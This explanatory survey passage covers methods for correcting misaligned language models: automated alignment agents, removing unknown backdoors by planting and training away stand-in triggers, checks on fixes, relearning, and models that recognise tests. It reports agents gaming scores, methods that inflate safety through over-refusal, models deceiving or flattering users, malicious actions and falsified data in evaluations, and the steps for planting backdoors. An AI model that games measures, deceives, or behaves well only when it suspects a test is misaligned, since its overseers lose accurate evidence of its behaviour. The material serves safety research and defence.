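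Sycophancy was harder to correct, and the best method closed only 26.4 percent of the gap. In that method, the agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to imitate the copy's predictions. When the researchers allowed only fine-tuning on example answers, with a free choice of data, the best result was 4.5 percent. Also letting the model imitate a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single search on one small model, but the differences between them suggest that training on good answers alone can be a weak correction.

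The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The 28 researchers had all published work on one of the failures, and each had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

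The gains generalised fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the open-ended conversations that an automated auditor conducted. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

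Instruction-following got worse in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The researchers' check for lost abilities did not reject these methods, because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

### How a better score can hide the fault

None of these agents had to explain a failure, but they relied entirely on a measure of it. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on the other. Anyone looking only at the first benchmark would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

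A model can also easily raise its safety score by refusing more requests. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, with ten failures scored together, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed all the checks reached 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check for excessive refusal. Chen and colleagues caught this because they had expected it and written a check in advance. They also checked whether models had become better at recognising tests, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would score very well. They would have had no check for a side effect that nobody expected.

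Even a broad set of benchmarks stops being informative at some point. For deception, the auditor rated the untrained model 7.5 on a scale where 10 is worst. A method near the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method brought it down to 5.7. The winning method therefore did better on the benchmarks without any further improvement in conversation. A method at the bottom of the ranking slightly improved every benchmark but made the model worse in conversation, with a rating of 8.1. Because the researchers tested only four methods for each of two failures, they leave open whether benchmark gains really stop carrying over to conversation beyond some point.

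The agents sometimes gamed the measure on purpose. Monitoring software found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats honest mistakes as the greater concern. It argues that where people cannot easily judge the work, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, which may leave developers confident in a model that is still misaligned.

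The agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has measured the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Developers would then have to supply only the transcripts, though somebody would still have to read them and notice that something was wrong.

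## Removing an unknown trigger by way of a known one

Retraining against a behaviour requires prompts that bring it out. If a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a trigger that nobody knows, developers have no bad answers to correct. They can train on good answers to ordinary prompts, but the model already behaves well on those, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through such training.

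Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train that one away. If both backdoors depend on the same parts of the model, removing the known one may disable the unknown one. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed an early version of this method in *Backdoor Collapse*, after noticing that known and unknown backdoors cluster in a model's activations. They report that it cut the average success rate of attacks to 4.41 percent.

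### Planting a stand-in

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, mostly studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Someone who has received a suspect model of this kind takes two steps:

1. Choose a trigger, such as an unusual word, and fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, each with a harmful answer. Mix in 200 harmful requests without the trigger, each with a refusal.
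2. Fine-tune the model again on 200 harmful requests that contain the chosen trigger, this time with refusals.

With LoRA, both steps together took less than nine minutes on one GPU for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A developer training a model on outside data can also plant the stand-in during that training.

In the second step, the model could learn to ignore the chosen word, which would leave the unknown trigger intact. Or it could lose the link between detecting a trigger and dropping its refusals. If the unknown trigger relies on the same link, that trigger would stop working too. The training data fits either outcome, so only an experiment can show which one occurs.

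### How alike two triggers are

To find out whether different triggers act on a model in similar ways, the researchers compared the changes they cause in its activations. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and let $x^t$ be the same prompt with trigger $t$ added. The trigger-activated change is the average difference over $n$ prompts:

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h_\ell(x_i^{t}) - h_\ell(x_i)\big].$$

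The similarity of two triggers is the cosine of the angle between $\Delta_\ell(t_1)$ and $\Delta_\ell(t_2)$, so a value of 1 means both triggers shift the activations in the same direction.

The experiment used three types of trigger: an inserted word or string, a writing style and a sentence structure. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types typically had 0.6 to 0.8. In earlier layers the similarity varied more.

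These figures could be high only because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues checked this first on the 4 of 99 prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the similarity in later layers was still high. They also used an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets harmful answers out of a model without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced answers with nearly the same meaning, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. The samples are small, but both checks suggest that similar answers do not fully explain the figures.

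### What happened to the unknown trigger

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 99 harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger. The stand-in's trigger was always an inserted word. Safety fine-tuning trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger. BEEAR, an earlier defence, searches for a disturbance to the activations that makes the model give harmful answers, then trains the model to resist it.

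| Type of unknown trigger | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | BEEAR | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Writing style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

GPT-4o rated the models' answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 10. The scores rose slightly with the stand-in method, from 5.30 to 5.44, 5.21 to 5.42 and 5.04 to 5.19. BEEAR reduced the score to 1.59 in the case where it worked best. However, the stand-in method lowered Mistral-7B's scores from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

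Planting the stand-in hardly affected the unknown trigger, which still worked 80 to 92 percent of the time on Llama. The improvement came when the researchers trained the stand-in away. That step used only refusals, but safety fine-tuning also taught refusals and did much less, which is evidence that the model had not just learned to refuse more. Two other tasks are better evidence, because refusing would not help with them. One backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with an insult, and the method cut its success rate from 100 to 1.5 percent. Another made Llama give wrong answers to maths problems. Removing the stand-in raised accuracy with the unknown trigger present from 2 to 70.5 percent, close to the 72 percent the model achieved without a trigger.

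The method also worked on three unknown backdoors at once. In Llama, their success rates fell from 82.83, 95.96 and 65.66 percent to 0, 3.03 and 0 percent. It worked in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and with full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the unknown triggers still succeeded 2 to 6 percent of the time. The small model's usefulness scores, already low at about 2, fell by 0.15 to 0.38. Each result comes from a single training run.

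### Removing one backdoor out of eight

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, published the same month, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how backdoors with different effects influence one another. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two put the text in upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

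The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which 1 percent of the passages contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on web text without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting during further training does not explain the suppression.

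The fixed sentences were an exception because they survived the removal of every other kind of backdoor, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does. The insult in the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues was also a fixed phrase, but there the stand-in and the unknown backdoor both produced it.

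To explain which removals carried over, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed each component of the model. Let $d_b$ list the average changes in activations after removing backdoor $b$, one number per attention head or other component, on texts that contain $b$'s trigger. Let $d_{b'}$ list the changes on the same texts after removing a different backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

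$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\, d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)} \,\big|.$$

If three components change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0 in one removal and by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in the other, the distance is 0.2. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the success rate of the surviving backdoor was about 0.9. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

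The measure helps explain why a removal carries over, but a defender can't use it on an unknown backdoor, because calculating $d_b$ requires $b$'s trigger and a version of the model with $b$ already removed.

Another limitation is that the triggers shared a form, so the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. However, these two backdoors had different effects on the output. Iwahana and colleagues used an inserted word to remove style and structure triggers that had the same effect on the output as the word did, so a shared form can't be the whole explanation.

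### When the behaviour is unknown too

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the unknown trigger produces. To see how much this matters, they tested a mismatch in which the known trigger made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests. The unknown trigger's success rate fell only from 79.80 to 61.62 percent in Llama and from 82.83 to 48.48 percent in Qwen. In Mistral it rose slightly, from 82.83 to 83.84 percent.

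They suggest planting several stand-in backdoors that cover many kinds of behaviour, which would take more computing power and might make the model less useful. A defender can check every possible output of an image classifier for signs of a backdoor, as Arazzi and Nocera (2026) do in *LoRA as Oracle*, but can't list every possible behaviour of a language model.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got better results in a setting where the defender knew neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent with tools, so that a location, network address, language or formal style could trigger a malicious action such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender then planted another backdoor, with a different trigger and action, and trained that one away.

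Planting the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, whereas it had done almost nothing in Llama. Some of the others survived, at full strength or weakened, and some were rerouted, so that the original trigger now produced the defender's chosen action. After the researchers trained the defender's backdoor away, the original one succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

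An attacker can make backdoors more likely to survive by planting several in the same model. When a model had two to four, the defender's planting of another erased only about 36 percent of them. Training the new one away still brought 19 of 21 below 5 percent.

These backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove together because the researchers built them all from the same template. When a trigger was present, the model first wrote a phrase announcing that it had detected one, then carried out the malicious action. Triggers of the same type shared the same phrase. When the original and planted triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor's action was never intact after planting, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the shared phrase. A real attacker would be unlikely to use the defender's template.

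The malicious action can disappear while the model still recognises the trigger. In one model, words related to the original trigger still ranked highly in the intermediate layers, even though the output was normal again. This fits the idea that the training breaks the link between trigger and action, but it also means that later training could restore that link.

### Suppressing the parts that backdoors share

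Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also planted known backdoors, but used them to find which parts of the model to reset. They began by undoing pieces of the weight change that had created a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Undoing all the changes to the attention layers left the backdoor working, while undoing all the changes to the MLP layers (which process each token separately) eliminated it. But the backdoor kept working unless they undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLP layers, and it also kept working when they shuffled the changes between layers. The backdoor was therefore spread across many layers, and a defender could not remove it by resetting just one.

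To find the parts involved, they make several pairs of models from the suspect one. They fine-tune one model in each pair on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor. If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the difference in channel $j$ between the models in pair $i$, the channel's score is

$$s_j = \operatorname*{mean}_i \|\Delta_{i,j}\| \;+\; \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_{i<k}\, \max\!\big(0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\big).$$

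An MLP channel scores highly if new backdoors change it a lot and in the same direction each time. The score compares versions of the suspect model with and without a new backdoor. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both versions, so its effect should largely cancel out. The method resets the highest-scoring 3 percent of channels in the 7B model and 8 percent in a 13B model, then fine-tunes each model on about 200 clean examples.

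Across five attacks, the average success rate of backdoors that trigger a refusal fell from 82.01 to 6.67 percent in the 7B model and from 84.75 to 26.46 percent in the 13B model. Using more pairs helped, but the benefit levelled off after about five pairs.

The evidence for a signature that all backdoors share is weaker than these results suggest. In one test, ranking channels only by the size of the change left a success rate of 10.26 percent, compared with 10.66 percent for the full score. Ranking only by agreement between pairs left 77.04 percent. So consistency across backdoors contributed little to the removal, though the full score preserved slightly more of the model's other abilities.

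Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, later tested this method on newer models. They compared it with their own method, which requires the trigger. The table gives average success rates over six attacks:

| Method | Trigger known? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.50% | 99.08% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.25% | 65.42% |
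| Li and Kim | No | 37.58% | 27.75% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% |

*Simulate and Eliminate* tests a method for removing backdoors with known triggers, which trains the model to give normal answers to ordinary prompts with the trigger added. This nearly eliminated backdoors that caused refusals, but backdoors that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84 to 91.5 percent of the time, perhaps because the training used general instructions instead of coding requests. When a known trigger stands in for an unknown one, the training may likewise need examples from the setting where the unknown trigger operates, and the defender may not know that setting.

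Kim and colleagues instead edit the weights without any further training. They take the average difference between activations on answers with and without the trigger, adjust it and scale it to length 1, which gives a backdoor direction $b$. Ablating $b$ alone made one model comply with harmful requests 14 percentage points more often, because $b$ overlapped with directions involved in refusing. They therefore collect four refusal directions in a matrix $R$ and change each output matrix $W$ to

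$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = b - RR^{\top}b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ at right angles to the refusal directions. The new matrix writes nothing along $b$ because $b^{\top}u = \|u\|^2$, and what it writes along the refusal directions stays the same because $R^{\top}u = 0$. With a further correction for changes in earlier layers, harmful answers rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

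This method is more precise than using a stand-in, but someone has to find the trigger first. *Lethe* (2025) uses a less precise method that doesn't require the trigger. It merges the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data to dilute the backdoor.

None of these results shows how well the defence would work against an attacker who expects it. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this, but they note that such an attacker might build a backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of likely stand-in triggers. The attacker would not know which trigger the defender will choose, but the choice made little difference in the experiments, so keeping it secret may not offer much protection.

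### Faults that nobody planted

A model can also learn a trigger by accident, as with the fishing trips and Python strings in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. A developer who suspected something similar could train the model to be misaligned when it sees a chosen word, then train that misalignment away. This would help only if the accidental trigger and the planted one shared a mechanism, and none of these studies tested that.

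Planted behaviour seems to use mechanisms the model already has, and an accidental fault could use them too. Lasnier and colleagues found that language-switching triggers work largely through the attention heads a model normally uses to choose its language. The overlap between backdoor and refusal directions also suggests this kind of reuse. For emergent misalignment, the toxic persona is an obvious candidate for such a mechanism.

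If a fault uses the same mechanisms as normal behaviour, removing it could damage that behaviour. Bouger and colleagues found that scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than a point compared with training on clean text. However, those benchmarks were in English, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at writing French.

The adversarial suffix got the same harmful answers out of a model as the two backdoors did, but its effect on the activations was less similar. A stand-in that produces similar behaviour may therefore not have the right mechanism. Researchers could test the method on Gemma's mistake with parameters named `max` and `min`, a natural fault whose trigger is known. They could train Gemma to make the same mistake with an invented name, remove that habit, and see whether the original names still cause the error.

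## Checking a fix that nobody can explain

Karvonen and colleagues traced Gemma's coding mistake to parameter names that suggest a range, so anyone who corrects it for `max` and `min` knows to test `upper` and `lower` too. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". A developer who has fixed a fault without an explanation cannot make such predictions, and can find out where the fault persists only by testing.

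### Six checks

| Check | What a pass shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original measurement | The fault is rarer on prompts like those that revealed it | Whether it is rarer anywhere else |
| Test unrelated contexts | The fix carries over to those contexts | How the model behaves in contexts nobody thought of |
| Measure abilities and refusals | The fix spared the abilities on the list | Whether it damaged others |
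| Continue ordinary training | The fix survives that kind and amount of training | Whether it survives other data or longer training |
| Train on a few examples of the fault | The fault does not return easily | Whether more examples would bring it back |
| Have an auditor who does not know the fix search again | A search free of the developer's assumptions found nothing | That there was nothing to find |

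In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), Tang and Khanna ran versions of the first five checks on a single fix. They studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the system prompt told them to please the user, both models would endorse a user's wrong answer to a factual question, even if they answered correctly without that prompt. The fix trained each model to give the same answer under pressure that it had given without pressure, which didn't require anyone to know why the models gave in.

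On new questions, deceptive answers fell from 66.6 to 0.7 percent in QwQ and from 50.4 to 2.5 percent in the DeepSeek model. The 2.5 percent is 3 answers out of 120, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.9 to 7.1 percent. A model with a low rate can also still have a related fault. A different fix, which only made the deceptive answers less likely, left QwQ with a rate of 2.5 percent. But in 20 of 25 answers that the researchers audited, the model had dropped the false claim and kept the flattery, telling users that their intuition was very close to the truth.

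The main fix carried over well to some other contexts. When users pushed back for three turns, QwQ gave in 3.0 percent of the time, down from 76.6 percent. The fix worked less well on prompts that gave the model a persona with a reason to lie. There, the rate of lying fell only by about half, from 44 to 21 percent in one model and from 35 to 18 percent in the other. Without an explanation, a developer has to guess which contexts to try. The training data is one guide, since it contained the cues that brought misalignment back in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, such as fishing trips and Python strings.

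The check for lost abilities found the most damage. Scores for school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but the two models went from keeping 27 and 28 of the 30 secrets that a prompt asked them to keep to keeping 2 each. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100 to 20 percent. The models had learned to ignore the system prompt because the answers they imitated were generated without one. Tang and Khanna repaired most of this by adding ordinary instructions to the training data, along with reasoning that acknowledged the pressure before dismissing it. They could do so only because they had tested whether the models kept secrets. Refusals also need their own test, since most of the rejected methods from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers failed a refusal test.

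The fix survived 100 steps of further training on honest answers to related questions. Other fixes have been less durable. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction from a labelled probe, misalignment returned in a second epoch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data tends to bring removed content back, even when the two don't overlap. A developer should therefore test a fix with the kind of data that the model's next round of training will contain.

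### Relearning

Training on the fault itself is a harsher test. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a common version, which trains the model on either 10 examples of the removed behaviour or 1,000 unrelated ones. In Tang and Khanna's experiment, ten training steps on deceptive answers raised the share of answers that their software flagged from 1.1 to 65.2 percent in QwQ and from 4.9 to 82.5 percent in the DeepSeek model. Training on examples from ten questions that the fix had never used had about the same effect. The improved version of the fix, which preserved the secrets, was hardly more resistant.

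A model can learn a fault from scratch, so relearning in a fixed model needs a comparison. Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had not given in before. The original models then gave in on 44 and 31 percent of those questions. The fixed models relearned the behaviour much more readily, which suggests that the fix had hidden it. Their activations still reflected the pressure, and a shift in the late layers seemed to counteract it.

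The ideal comparison is with a model that never learned the fault. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators by retraining them without the data to be forgotten. Every edited model relearned less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on faces. The models' behaviour just after the edit would not have predicted this difference.

A model can also resist relearning because the edit has destroyed its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tried to restore dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge to 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions that otherwise still worked regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while versions whose general abilities had collapsed regained little. Resistance to relearning therefore counts as a pass only if the model has also passed the check on abilities.

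Developers can train a model to withstand the attack. Tang and Khanna simulated relearning during the fix, and ten examples then restored the behaviour in only 4.0 percent of QwQ's answers. Twenty-five examples overcame the protection, and the model used its context even less than before. The strongest resistance that Barez and colleagues describe comes from leaving the material out of the original training data. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from the start without information about biological threats, withstood 10,000 steps of training on it.

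### What an outside search adds

Developers who know which behaviour a fix targets tend to test for that behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example. OpenAI had changed its training in several ways to make Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, both models faced very hard hacking exercises with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own simulated exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

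An empty search is worth only as much as the searcher's record. In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat with its target found the hidden behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a fault remains, and such an agent finds nothing. The probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.645}{0.5 \times 0.645 + 0.5} \approx 39\%.$$

### How much a clean result proves

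If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

GRASP produced no misaligned answers out of 800 in the insecure code experiment, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.37 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 3,700 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure.

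Small tests easily miss real faults. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 800 runs would have had about a 25 percent chance of finding nothing, and a test of 100 runs, the number Apollo used for Sol, would have had an 84 percent chance.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. The GRASP model gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, for 800 in total. If failure depends mainly on the question, the test is closer to eight trials than to 800, and the limit for eight trials is 31 percent.

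More trials do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. Let $w$ be the share of real uses that the test leaves out. The overall failure rate is

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{tested}} + w\, r_{\text{untested}},$$

and the test puts a limit only on $r_{\text{tested}}$. Suppose 1 percent of users write from a fishing trip. The model misbehaves with them 8.7 percent of the time, as in one experiment of Dubiński and colleagues, and never with anyone else. It then fails 870 times in a million uses. A developer who ran 300,000 independent trials without a fishing trip would see no failures and set the limit at 10 in a million. With three million trials, the limit would be 1 in a million and even further from the truth.

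The remedy is to draw the test from real use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Each model wrote the next turn, and another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. It found no case of the most serious kind, in which a bad action is part of a broader plan, so the upper limit on the rate of such cases is about 55 per million for tasks like these. That limit assumes that the monitor misses nothing, but OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour than Sol's did. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, the limit would be about 110 per million. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers.

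### Models that recognise tests

Even a test built from realistic prompts comes from the wrong distribution if the model can tell it is a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The models were asked to identify tests, so these scores may overstate how often they notice on their own. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models studied.

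Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always say so. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case reported by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

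It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Recognition can also make behaviour worse as well as better. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it believed nobody could get hurt. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident left the same doubt.

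Recognition does the most harm to comparisons before and after a fix. If a model recognises a share $a$ of the test cases, the measured failure rate is

$$m = a\, r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\, r_{\text{unrecognised}}.$$

A fix can lower the measured rate of a behaviour by making the model think more often that it is being tested, without changing how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Training on prompts that look like tests could easily have this effect.

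A developer can estimate how much recognising tests might distort the comparison. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra mentioned being tested 9.6 percent of the time and Sol 2.8 percent. In the worst case, neither model misbehaves when it recognises a test, and both misbehave equally often otherwise. Recognition at these rates would then give Astra only 7 percent fewer flags than Sol, since $0.904/0.972 \approx 0.93$. Astra actually had 53 percent fewer. To explain that whole difference, Astra would have had to recognise about 55 percent of the tasks, mostly without mentioning it. That seems unlikely, because another model trying to tell the replays from the originals was wrong 42.6 percent of the time, and guessing would make it wrong 50 percent of the time. This estimate offers no similar reassurance about Apollo's tests, where Astra mentioned being tested in up to half of the samples.

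Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment on a model that its developers had trained to behave differently in tests. Adjusting the model's activations made it behave in a test as it did with real users. This method requires a label for the awareness, but not for the fault.

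### Whether a correction requires understanding

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present both sides of this dispute. The case for understanding is that behavioural evidence cannot cover conditions nobody has tested. Two models can give identical answers on a test even if one relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. And if a model keeps learning after its release, the results describe a version that no longer exists. New conditions have changed earlier assessments before. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

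The case against relying on explanations is that they are often partial or wrong, and a wrong one is worse than none if it persuades people to stop testing. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe. Another team might remove such a mechanism, and a backup might take over. Even a correct explanation does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say that many of their explanations are probably partly incorrect, although experiments supported them.

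If analysts find no deceptive mechanism in the parts of a model they examined, there could still be one in the rest, just as a model that didn't fail in 800 trials could still fail in others. Barez and colleagues therefore want analysts to state what share of the model they covered.

Which side has the better argument depends on how much harm a failure does. A developer could tolerate 3,700 unwanted mentions of goblins in a million answers, but not 3,700 attacks on other people's computers. When failures are visible and easy to undo, behavioural evidence is enough, because ordinary use soon provides a far larger sample than any test, drawn from the situations in which people actually use the model. An explanation would add little for the effort it takes. Barez and colleagues note that one tool for tracing a model's computations can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a model of only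 9 billion parameters. They think developers should generally be free to release models that meet rigorous practical thresholds, except where the stakes are high.

The case for understanding a fix is much stronger when a single failure could be catastrophic. Showing by testing alone that the failure rate is below one in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a failure, all drawn from the right distribution, on a model that didn't recognise any of them as a test. Even then, the available explanations may be unreliable. A partial explanation can help to find failures, since anyone can test the ones it predicts, but it can't rule out others.

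Monitoring is one precaution that does not depend on settling the dispute. Barez and colleagues write that a simple probe could detect when the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were active, with an AUROC above 0.99, although safety training had failed to remove them. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's use inside the company, and it now monitors all external use in which the model operates tools. It still regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and says nothing can substitute for it.
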